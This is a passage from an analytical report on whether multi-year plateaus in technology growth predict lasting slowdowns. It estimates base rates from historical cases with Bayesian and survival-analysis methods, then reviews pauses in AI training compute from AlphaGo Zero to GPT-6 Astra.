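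None of these studies measured spending on research or production, which Sood and colleagues list as a limitation. Performance can stay flat while investment rises, as when firms spend more to get past an obstacle, and chips kept improving while investment was flat. The waits are therefore evidence about how technologies improve, but they can't provide a base rate for what happens after spending or project size levels off.

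The definition of a step also matters, because any improvement counts, however small. The typical step in arc-discharge lighting was about 11%, so many steps were probably smaller than that. Under the 10% rule for plateaus, some waits between steps would merge into longer ones.

The data include a technology only once someone sells a product that uses it, so they omit technologies that failed in the laboratory or whose developers ran out of money before they had something to sell. This bias is milder than the one in Wilson's sample of successful energy technologies, but it also makes recovery look more likely than it is. Sood and colleagues chose their six markets partly because they had long records, which may favour markets that lasted.

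The published fitting method uses only the time between one improvement and the next, so it leaves out waits that have not ended. If a technology improved in 1985 and 1990 and has been flat since, the method counts the five-year wait and ignores the years after 1990. The longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished when the data end, so the averages in the table are probably too short. They also never include the final wait of a technology that has stopped improving for good.

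### Technologies that lost investors' favour

Research on hype cycles is more relevant to investment, because it covers technologies that investors were excited about and then abandoned. Gartner publishes an annual chart that places new technologies on a curve of expectations. The curve rises to a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs to a plateau. Gartner uses "plateau" to mean productive, widespread use, not a halt.

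The best-known estimate of how many technologies recover comes from The Economist. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) traced technologies through Gartner's charts over time and estimated that six in ten of those that entered the trough did not rise again. Perhaps a fifth of all the technologies went through the whole cycle, from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. If these are the four in ten that recovered from the trough, about half of all the technologies must have entered it. Many of the others became widely used without a bust, as cloud computing did.

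The estimate extends 2016 work by the investor Michael Mullany, which Machine Learning Times reposted as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to the summary in *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany concluded that many technologies die and that others make progress when nobody is paying attention. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

One advantage of Gartner's charts as a source is that its analysts choose new technologies before anyone knows which will succeed, so the charts include failures as well as successes. The Economist lists Web3 and 3D printers for the home among the technologies that have not come back.

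But the 40% figure is rough. Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, and Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it was hard to say anything definitive from "vibe-based data". The Economist added "number-crunching" of its own but did not explain it. Whoever does the counting also has to decide whether a technology dropped off the chart because it failed, became ordinary or got a new name.

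The estimate also sets no deadline for recovery. A technology still in the trough counts as not having risen, whether it fell out of favour 15 years ago or last year. Artificial intelligence, for example, went through periods of enthusiasm and disappointment from the 1960s on, and research interest in it was still declining as late as 2020. A count made that year would have included it among the technologies that had not recovered.

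The 40% also describes a different event from a plateau in investment, so it should not be used as the chance that growth in a large industry will resume. Many technologies enter the trough before anyone has built much with them, so they have no history of doubling that a plateau could interrupt. A technology can also lose its reputation while spending on it keeps growing. The figure is still a reminder that recovery is not automatic, and Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle, points out that even Gartner's 2018 guide allows for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau".

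### Can related technologies restart growth?

The counts say little about why some technologies start growing again. Roman and Bertolotti propose one mechanism in a mathematical model, in which progress in related technologies raises the ceiling on a stalled one. Each technology grows along a logistic curve, but with a ceiling that can move:

growth of y = r × y × (1 − y / u)

growth of u = σ × (sum of the gaps between its neighbours' levels and y, or zero if that sum is negative)

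Here y is the technology's level of development, u is its ceiling, r is its own growth rate, and σ sets how strongly its neighbours in a network of related technologies affect it. The simulations shown use ten technologies, each with five neighbours.

Suppose a technology has stalled at its ceiling of 100 and its five neighbours have all reached 120. The gaps add up to 100, so with σ at 0.01 the ceiling starts to rise by one unit per period, and the technology can grow again. If the neighbours had also stalled at 100, the ceiling would not rise. The most advanced technology in the network therefore gets no such increase until others overtake it.

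A network of technologies advances further when the technologies grow slowly but are strongly linked than when they grow fast but are weakly linked. This is probably because fast-growing technologies reach their ceilings and close the gaps between them before the ceilings have had time to rise.

Almost all of this is assumption. Roman and Bertolotti chose the equations so that a stalled technology could restart, and they picked parameter values to illustrate typical behaviour without fitting them to any industry. They also assumed that ceilings never fall. Their data are performance records for microprocessors and large language models, plus 6.1 million sales of NFTs (tradable digital certificates, often for artworks) between 2017 and 2021. They compare these data with the simulations only by the general shape of the curves.

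Roman and Bertolotti compare the restart in their model with the move to several cores per microprocessor after clock speed levelled off. The example doesn't fit very well, because the later growth was in another measure and clock speed itself never started rising again.

The model's results also change when it includes supply, demand and investment. In the simple version, strong links between technologies help stalled ones recover and produce steady growth. In the fuller version, strong links cause irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Roman and Bertolotti still recommend policies that spread innovation more widely, along with slower investment, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

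It is still plausible that advances in one technology can revive progress in another. Sood and colleagues note that magnetic storage improved partly because of advances in semiconductors and fibre optics. Wartime steels may have helped steam turbines in the same way. These examples show that the mechanism exists, but nobody has counted how often a technology stayed stalled while related technologies improved.

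## How to estimate the base rate from few cases

The histories of aircraft, power stations and chips include 15 plateaus that fit the definition at least roughly. Of the 13 with a clear result after ten years, 12 were lasting slowdowns. That suggests a base rate of about 90%, but the cases are few, several share a cause, and many are on the list because their plateaus were long enough to become well known.

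### Fifteen plateaus

| Series | Start | Length (years) | Missed doublings | Main cause | At 10 years | At 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US steam turbine unit | 1929 | 25 | 5–6 | Depression and war | Lasting | Lasting |
| Largest rocket | 1967 | 55 | – | Only customer stopped buying | Lasting | Lasting |
| Largest US steam turbine unit | 1972 | 28+ | 4+ | Technical faults, then weak demand | Lasting | Lasting |
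| Fastest airliner | 1976 | 50+ | 3–4 | Fuel costs and noise | Lasting | Lasting |
| Reactor construction starts | 1976 | 49+ | – | Weak demand and high costs | Lasting | Lasting |
| Refining capacity, OECD and former Soviet bloc | 1979 | 28+ | – | Oil shocks | Lasting | Lasting |
| Gas plant construction, OECD | About 1980 | About 10 | – | Oil shocks and fuel rules | Unclear | Resumed |
| Largest gas-fired unit | 1980 | 20+ | 2+ | Small units worked well | Lasting | No data |
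| Largest airliner | 1983 | 24 | 3 | Demand for smaller aircraft | Lasting | Lasting |
| Largest reactor | 1984 | 34 | 6 | Weak demand and high costs | Lasting | Lasting |
| Chip makers' capital spending | 2000 | 18 | 2 | Overbuilding | Lasting | Lasting |
| Wafer area | 2001 | 25+ | 3 | Equipment makers had little to gain | Lasting | Lasting |
| Processor clock speed | 2004 | 3 | 1 | Heat | Lasting | Due in 2029 |
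| Spending on renewable power | 2010s | Several | – | Falling equipment prices | Unclear | Not due |
| Fastest listed supercomputer | 2013 | 3 | 3 | Slow growth in public budgets | Resumed | Due in 2038 |

A plus sign means the plateau was still going when the data ended, and a dash means the earlier doubling time is unknown. Wilson gives a maximum of 5–10 MW for the largest gas-fired unit in 1910, so the record doubled every nine or ten years before 1980. The rocket plateau ended in 2022, when NASA's Space Launch System first flew.

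Two results at ten years are unclear because growth returned so close to the date of the check. Gas plant construction counts as a resumption at 25 years because the boom was well under way by then, although Wilson's data end a few years before that check. The result for chip makers' spending is based on constant dollars and could change within a year. The table leaves out sales of chip-making equipment because including them would count the same slump twice.

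A plateau can end without growth resuming. Eight of these plateaus ended, but growth clearly returned to at least half its old rate after only three: the turbine plateau of 1929, gas plant construction and the supercomputers. Clock speed, for example, passed the 10% margin after three years and then hardly rose.

### From a count to a probability

Dividing 12 by 13 gives 92%, but a raw share is unreliable with so few cases. If the supercomputers had not recovered, the share would have been 100%, yet 13 cases can't show that growth never resumes. The usual solution is to start with a prior, a distribution describing what someone believes about the base rate before counting any cases.

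The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who knows very little. It has the same effect as adding half a lasting slowdown and half a resumption to the count. With r lasting slowdowns in n cases, the result is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean and standard deviation are:

mean = (r + 0.5) / (n + 1)

standard deviation = √(mean × (1 − mean) / (n + 2))

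At ten years, the mean is 12.5 / 14, or 89%, and the standard deviation is √(0.893 × 0.107 / 15), or 8 percentage points.

| Check | Lasting slowdowns | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 of 13 | 89% | 8 points | 69–99% |
| 25 years | 10 of 11 | 88% | 9 points | 65–99% |

The choice of prior makes little difference here. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one whole case of each kind, gives 13/15, or 87%, at ten years.

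Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they assume that the cases are independent random draws from all plateaus. If the list has missed ten plateaus that ended quickly and led to a resumption, adding them would lower the ten-year estimate to 12.5 / 24, or 52%, far below the bottom of the interval. The way the cases were selected therefore matters more than the choice of formula.

### Plateaus that have not ended

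Counting plateaus only at fixed dates wastes information. The supercomputer case can't be included in the 25-year count until 2038, and a plateau that has lasted 24 years is counted the same as one that has lasted 11. Leaving out unfinished plateaus would be worse, because they include many of the longest ones.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a plateau lasts longer than t years. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it from the lengths at which plateaus ended. For each such length up to t, it divides the number of plateaus that continued by the number still running just before, then multiplies these fractions together. An unfinished plateau is included for as long as it has been observed, then drops out without counting as an ending.

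Fourteen of the plateaus have a usable length. (Renewable spending does not, because its starting date is too uncertain.)

| Years since start | Running just before | Ended | Calculation | Share still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 12/14 | 86% |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 0.857 × 11/12 | 79% |
| 18 | 11 | 1 | 0.786 × 10/11 | 71% |
| 24 | 9 | 1 | 0.714 × 8/9 | 63% |
| 25 | 8 | 1 | 0.635 × 7/8 | 56% |
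| 34 | 4 | 1 | 0.556 × 3/4 | 42% |
| 55 | 1 | 1 | 0.417 × 0/1 | 0% |

The number of plateaus still running falls from 11 to 9 between the third and fourth rows. One plateau ended at 18 years, and the other, for the largest gas-fired unit, leaves the count because its data end after 20 years. The zero in the last row means only that the longest plateau in the set, the one in rockets, has ended.

The eight plateaus that ended had a median length of 21 years, but including the unfinished ones in a Kaplan–Meier estimate raises the median to 34 years. Estimates of the share still running are rough, with standard errors of 11 percentage points at ten years and 14 at 25 years.

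The same method works for resumptions if a plateau that ended without one is treated as a case that has not yet had one. Growth clearly resumed in three cases, after 3, 10 and 25 years. The share still without a resumption is 13/14 after three years, 12/14 after ten, and 12/14 × 9/10, or 77%, after 25. The chance of a resumption within 25 years is therefore 23%, compared with 12% from the count at fixed dates. The first figure is higher mainly because it includes the supercomputers and because it counts a resumption after the 1929 turbine plateau as soon as fast growth began, without the three-year wait that the check requires.

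### Does a longer wait make an ending less likely?

Whether a multi-year plateau predicts a lasting slowdown depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a plateau ends now, given that it has lasted this long. If every plateau had the same constant hazard rate, one that had lasted 20 years would be as likely to end next year as one that had lasted five.

Plateaus have different causes. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that having lasted longer can predict lasting longer still, even when nothing about the individual case changes. Suppose half of all plateaus come from overbuilding and have a 20% chance of ending each year, while half come from physical limits and have a 2% chance. The average chance of ending in the first year is 11%. After ten years, about 11% of the first group and 82% of the second remain, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining plateaus come from physical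 limits. The average chance of ending has dropped to about 4% a year, even though each remaining plateau is as likely to end in a given year as it was at the start.

A forecaster with no comparable cases might use Laplace's rule to predict a plateau's future from its length alone. If an event happened S times in T trials, the rule gives its probability in the next trial as (S + 1) / (T + 2). The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with earthquakes, but the arithmetic is the same for a plateau. After ten flat years, counting the decade as one trial gives a 2/3 chance of ten more flat years, while counting each year as a trial gives 11/21, or 52%.

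To remove this dependence on the unit of time, Sevilla and Erdil divide time into ever smaller pieces. For something that has lasted T years without ending, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is then:

1 / (1 + t/T)

After ten flat years, the chance of ten more is exactly one half.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula from a different argument. He reasoned that someone who comes across a thing at a random moment in its life has a 50% chance of being in the first half, so the thing has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again. He thought of this in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He also tested the method on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges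 he had given.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that these successes don't justify the way Gott uses his rule. The argument from a random moment holds across a large group of things of all ages, but it doesn't give the odds for one thing whose age is known. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and, for each of the six that were over ten years old, offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not reach twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

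When other cases are available, Caves recommends using their survival function, S, instead. The chance that a plateau of age T lasts another t years is then S(T + t) / S(T). The table shows this estimate for the 14 plateaus alongside the one from Gott's rule.

| Years already flat | Plateau ends within 10 years: past cases | Growth resumes within 10 years: past cases | Plateau ends within 10 years: Gott's rule |
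|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 0% | 50% |
| 20 | 22% | 10% | 33% |
| 30 | 25% | 0% | 25% |

In the past cases, the chance that a plateau ends does not fall steadily as the plateau gets longer. But most of the percentages depend on one or two endings, so they don't show a real rise either. No case in the list resumed in the years marked zero, but that doesn't mean resumption is impossible.

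The two methods disagree most at three years, and both are probably wrong there. Gott's rule doesn't account for how long large projects take to plan and build. It also assumes that the plateau is observed at a random moment, but people start asking about a plateau once it is noticeable. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does badly when there is reason to expect a long wait but the observation period is short. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends using empirical reference classes instead, because the ordinary rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events. But the list of past cases probably leaves out many short plateaus, so 8% is too low. The true chance is between 8% and 77%, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

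Pooling the cases gives a more stable estimate. The 14 plateaus lasted about 372 years in total, and eight of them ended. If they all had the same constant hazard rate, Sevilla and Erdil's formula for several events would put the chance that a plateau ends in the next ten years at 1 − (1 + 10/372)⁻⁹, or 21%, however long it has already lasted. That assumption isn't exactly true, but 14 cases are too few to show how the hazard rate changes with time.

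### Could the flat years be chance?

A series with healthy average growth can still have several bad years in a row. To judge how often this should happen, a forecaster needs a model of how much growth varies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a random walk with drift:

log of this year's value = log of last year's value + μ + random change

The drift, μ, is the average yearly growth in logarithms, and the random changes have standard deviation σ. After k years, expected growth is kμ, while the random part has a standard deviation of σ√k if the yearly changes are independent. The probability that the series ends no higher than it began is therefore:

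Φ(−μ√k / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With a drift of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a period of four years, the formula gives Φ(−1), so a four-year period chosen in advance has about a 16% chance of ending no higher than it began. Forty years contain ten such periods without overlap, and the chance that at least one of them ends no higher than it began is 82%.

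Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies and found that a good or bad year tended to carry over into the next. They got the best match to past forecasting errors by adding 0.63 of the previous year's surprise to each year's change. The table shows the effect for the same drift and standard deviation.

| Years | Chance of ending no higher: independent changes | Chance of ending no higher: correlated changes |
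|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 22% |
| 9 | 7% | 13% |
| 16 | 2% | 7% |

The drift is also uncertain. If a forecaster had to estimate the drift and the standard deviation from only five earlier years, the four-year figure for independent changes would rise from 16% to about 25%.

Investment probably varies more than the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied. Chip makers' capital spending, for example, swung sharply around 2000. Before then, it had been doubling every ten years, which corresponds to an annual drift of 0.07. If the annual standard deviation was 0.35, a rough guess for such a cyclical industry, there was a 27% chance that spending would be no higher ten years later. The real chance was greater because the ten years are counted from the peak of a boom. The chip plateau is therefore weak evidence that the industry's long-run growth rate changed.

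A low probability suggests an interruption of the old trend, but the test can't show whether growth will resume. The Depression and the faults in steam turbines both stopped growth for far longer than chance could plausibly explain, so the test would have given a low probability for both. Growth resumed after the Depression, but by 2000 it had not resumed after the turbine faults. A high probability doesn't guarantee recovery either, because the calculation assumes that the old drift still applies.

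Even if the drift still applies, a random walk does not return to its old path. Bad years permanently lower the level from which later growth starts. A forecaster who expects spending to catch up after a plateau is using a different model, in which shocks are temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The test does not apply to the largest build, which is a running maximum. It usually stays the same for several years and then jumps, whereas a random walk moves up or down every year. For records, it is better to look at how long the gaps between them usually are. If records arrived at random every four years on average, the chance of four years without one would be 37%. Such a gap would be much more surprising if builders had broken the record every year for two decades.

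### Does a plateau predict anything?

Even if 90% of plateaus turned into lasting slowdowns, a plateau would be useless as a warning if growth also slowed in 90% of technologies without one. This is a serious possibility, because fast growth rarely lasts. Farmer and Lafond found that over periods longer than about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than past trends implied, though they had less data for such periods.

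To find out whether plateaus predict slowdowns, a researcher needs a comparison group of technologies that were growing equally fast but did not plateau. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Later slowdown | No later slowdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No plateau | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

In this example, growth later slowed in 80% of the technologies with a plateau and 40% of those without, so the risk of a slowdown was twice as high with a plateau. If 64 of the 80 technologies without a plateau had also slowed, the risk would be 80% in both groups and a plateau would predict nothing. The 15 historical cases supply only the top row, technologies with a plateau, so they can't show which of these situations is closer to the truth.

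Bayes' rule shows how much a plateau should change a forecast. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after = odds before × (share of slowdowns preceded by a plateau / share of non-slowdowns preceded by a plateau)

Before we know whether a technology has had a plateau, the odds of a slowdown are 48 to 52, or 0.92. A plateau came before 16 of the 48 slowdowns (33%) and 4 of the 52 other outcomes (7.7%), so plateaus were 4.3 times as common before slowdowns as before other outcomes. Multiplying 0.92 by 4.3 gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of a slowdown, which matches the table.

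Outcomes for both groups also have to cover the same years. A plateau that has lasted ten years is by definition a lasting slowdown at the ten-year check, so the plateau does not predict the slowdown. A fair test would identify every plateau after its third year and measure growth only from then on. It would compare each one with a technology that had grown at a similar rate but had not gone flat, measured over the same years.

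### Biases in the list

The most serious bias comes from choosing cases by how they turned out. Long plateaus become famous, while a three-year gap between two airliners gets little notice unless someone looks for it. The remedy is to start with a complete register, such as every power station unit or every airliner that entered service, and list every plateau in it before looking at what happened next. Sood and Tellis did something similar for performance in their study of 36 technologies.

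Complete data don't help if a researcher then removes the awkward cases. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and onshore gas pipelines. This was reasonable for forecasting technologies that were improving. But they judged improvement over each whole series, so a technology that improved for ten years and then got steadily worse could be dropped. A study of plateaus needs such cases, and a better filter would use only the data from before the plateau.

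Wilson's requirement that a series fit an S-curve has the opposite effect. It excluded industries, such as solar power, that were still growing too fast for him to estimate a ceiling. This overrepresents series that have levelled off and makes levelling off look more common than it is. For gas power and refineries, he also chose the end of the first growth phase to make the curve fit as well as possible. A study of plateaus should keep series with irregular growth, mark unfinished ones as censored, and set the start of each plateau by a fixed rule.

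Another problem is that some plateaus share a cause, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Six of the 15 plateaus are in energy and began between 1972 and 1984, when the oil shocks and slower growth in electricity demand affected the whole industry. The crash of 2001 affected both chip makers' spending and wafer size.

One remedy is to treat each group as a single case. At ten years, this leaves 7 lasting slowdowns in 8 cases. The mean falls from 89% to 83%, the standard deviation rises from 8 to 12 points, and the 95% interval widens to 55–99%. At 25 years, four of the five energy series with a result were lasting slowdowns, so the group counts as 0.8 of a lasting slowdown. The total is then 5.8 lasting slowdowns in 6 cases, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 11 points. This correction may go too far, since gas plants and refineries had different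 outcomes after the same shock. The estimates with and without grouping reflect reasonable limits on how much independent evidence the list contains.

### Choosing the reference class

Bent Flyvbjerg developed reference class forecasting for large construction projects, building on Kahneman and Tversky's work on neglected base rates. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and only then considers how the new project might differ. This stops people from relying entirely on the details of their own case. The forecaster still has to choose the group, so the difficulty Hájek described remains.

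The 11 plateaus with a result at 25 years show how much the choice can matter.

| Reference class | Lasting slowdowns at 25 years | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest builds and unit sizes | 6 of 6 | 93% | 9 points |
| Industry totals | 3 of 4 | 70% | 19 points |
| Performance | 1 of 1 | 75% | 25 points |

The prior matters more in such small groups, especially when every case had the same outcome. For the six largest builds and unit sizes, Laplace's rule gives 88% instead of 93%. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) discusses changes to Laplace's rule that give predictions closer to common sense, but no such rule can make up for having only six cases.

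Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. A forecaster should choose two or three plausible classes before looking at their outcomes and report the estimate from each. If the estimates differ widely, the forecast should be equally uncertain. For a question about an industry's total spending, the four industry totals are the closest match. They suggest a 70% chance of a lasting slowdown at 25 years, before any reduction for the short plateaus that are probably missing from the list.

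## Pauses in AI training budgets so far

The size of the largest AI training runs has plateaued at most once, from 2017 to 2021. Whether that period counts as a plateau depends on how much computing a single Go-playing program used. Growth has slowed or paused at other times, but never for three years. Developers now publish so little about their newest models that outsiders can't tell whether the largest training runs are still growing.

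### Two cuts in research funding

AI research twice lost much of its funding before large training runs existed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for the British government, which then ended most of its support. The American defence research agency, DARPA, cut its grants at about the same time. Funding recovered a little under ten years later, in the early 1980s, after Japan announced a programme to build intelligent computers and Britain and the United States responded with their own.

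The second pause took much longer to end. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA soon cut its grants again. Researchers carried on through the 1990s, often under other names such as machine learning, but spending rose sharply only after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

Neither cut can be included in the count of plateaus, because no consistent annual series of AI spending covers those years. A few government agencies funded most AI research, so a few officials could end the growth in spending, as happened with the Saturn V.

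### The gap after AlphaGo Zero

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run, gives a longer record than training budgets. In October 2017, Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. No clearly larger run appeared until May 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, whose training run Epoch AI estimates at 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

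Estimates differ on whether GPT-3 broke the record. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that one of the largest models of 2020, evidently GPT-3, used 600,000 times as much computing as the network that won the 2012 contest. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much as that network. By those figures, GPT-3 doubled AlphaGo Zero's record after two years and seven months, too short a gap to count as a plateau.

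Other estimates put AlphaGo Zero slightly above GPT-3. By those estimates, the record did not clearly rise until October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced the language model Megatron-Turing NLG, so the plateau lasted four years. Training compute among the ten largest models grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020, doubling every 4.3 months, so four years would be about 11 missed doublings. Reactor size missed only six doublings in its 34-year plateau. Yet training compute recovered almost at once, which suggests that the number of missed doublings does little to predict whether growth will return.

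The AlphaGo programs were also unusual. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, and Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as outliers. Language models started with far less training compute and caught up around 2020. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, with no sign of a four-year halt. The gap looks more like the one after the Smith-Putnam wind turbine, a very large early machine that made a young technology appear to stall. A forecaster who still counts the gap should record it as a probable resumption, with the ten-year check due in October 2027.

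### Epoch AI's tests for a break

Growth can slow without stopping, and such a slowdown would not count as a plateau under the rules. Epoch AI looked for changes in growth among models released between 2010 and May 2024. It compared steady exponential growth with three alternatives: a change in growth rate on one date, the same change with a jump in level, and growth that keeps speeding up. It scored each with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

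The table shows the results for a model with a single change in the growth rate. The third column gives the share of resamples in which that model beat one with steady growth.

| Models | Growth per year over the whole period | Change in rate preferred | Best date for the change | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 4.1× | 42% | No reliable date | – |
| Ten largest at the time | 5.3× | 100% | January 2018 | 3.3× |
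| Ten largest, without the two AlphaGo programs | 5.3× | 100% | January 2018 | 4.2× |
| Ten largest language models since June 2017 | 10× | 98% | June 2020 | 5.0× |

Growth in the compute used to train the largest models therefore did slow, probably around 2018, although the date and the later growth rate both depend on how the test treats AlphaGo. Even at 4.2-fold a year, compute doubled about every six months, which is far from a plateau.

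Epoch AI doesn't know the cause. It suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of that hardware. Runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to assemble. The tests use data through May 2024, which covers only about a year after GPT-4's release.

### The slowdown CSET expected in 2022

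In January 2022, CSET wrote that an "impending slowdown may have already begun" because training was becoming too expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models created traffic jams between processors that were difficult to manage. CSET thought it almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to sustain the previous decade's growth.

It was right that growth would not continue at the fastest estimated rate. OpenAI had calculated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. If that rate had continued after GPT-3, GPT-4 would have used about 14 times as much compute as it did.

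CSET's figure of 600,000-fold growth in training compute between 2012 and 2020 is equivalent to 5.7-fold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which implies growth of 4.5-fold a year since GPT-3. The rate of doubling had therefore fallen by about 13%. Growth did slow, but anyone who read the report as a warning of a plateau would have been badly wrong about the next three years.

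Money turned out to be the easiest obstacle to overcome. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the CSET report, said in 2025 that "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy", according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Developers also learned to coordinate more processors. GPT-4 reportedly needed about 25,000 chips, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 for one run in 2026. The chip shortage didn't hold developers back until after GPT-4.

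### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

The clearest pause came in the models that people used. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached 56 times GPT-4's level in that time. OpenAI had increased training compute around 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

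Developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for example with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

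Suppose a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training might perform as well. The saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks, but it explains why a developer might choose a smaller training run.

OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Doing so would have taken more high-quality post-training data and more experiments, which take longer on larger models. OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

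Computing power was also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have occupied roughly half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips for experiments and to run the models its customers already used.

OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its final training run got smaller with GPT-5. Someone looking at GPT-5 alone would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI's investment was falling.

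This period does not count as a plateau under the rules because a threefold rise is far above the 10% margin and two and a half years is too short. But growth was less than a third of the earlier rate, so a count of plateaus would leave out a real slowdown for state-of-the-art models.

The record for the largest training run kept rising, although the models trained with the most compute were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming competitors on benchmarks. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4, which works out to about fourfold growth a year.

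### Why Epoch AI expected growth to return

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that developers would soon run out of gains they could get for little extra spending. When post-training uses only 1% of training compute, tripling it barely raises the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and tripling it again would double the whole training budget.

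Epoch AI therefore expected post-training growth to slow within little more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Companies were also still building data centres, which would give them far more compute for each run. Even so, You did not expect a pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

Growth was not certain to return, since developers might run short of good text for pre-training or good problems for reinforcement learning. A developer can also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's training compute should include the larger model's. Two forecasters could disagree about whether growth had returned simply because they counted compute differently.

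### What is known about the models of 2026

In September 2026, fourteen months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If there really was no larger run, training compute missed 2.7 doublings relative to its trend of fivefold growth a year, almost as many as airliner size missed in 24 years. But larger runs may have gone unreported, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their leading models. When developers disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates the compute by other means.

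OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we’ve trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that OpenAI had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that there were plans to bring 400,000 online for future work.

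The number of chips is not enough to calculate training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training in its cost estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. With 100,000 of these chips, OpenAI would have matched Grok 4's training compute in a little over nine weeks at 35% utilisation, or 22 weeks at 15%. OpenAI hasn't said how long it trained GPT-6 Astra, so the model may or may not have set a record.

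The same uncertainty affects training budgets. Lowering utilisation from 35% to 15% multiplies the estimated cost of a run by 2.3, so a 10% margin is hard to apply to any single model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million. There is no comparable public figure for GPT-6 Astra or its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects.

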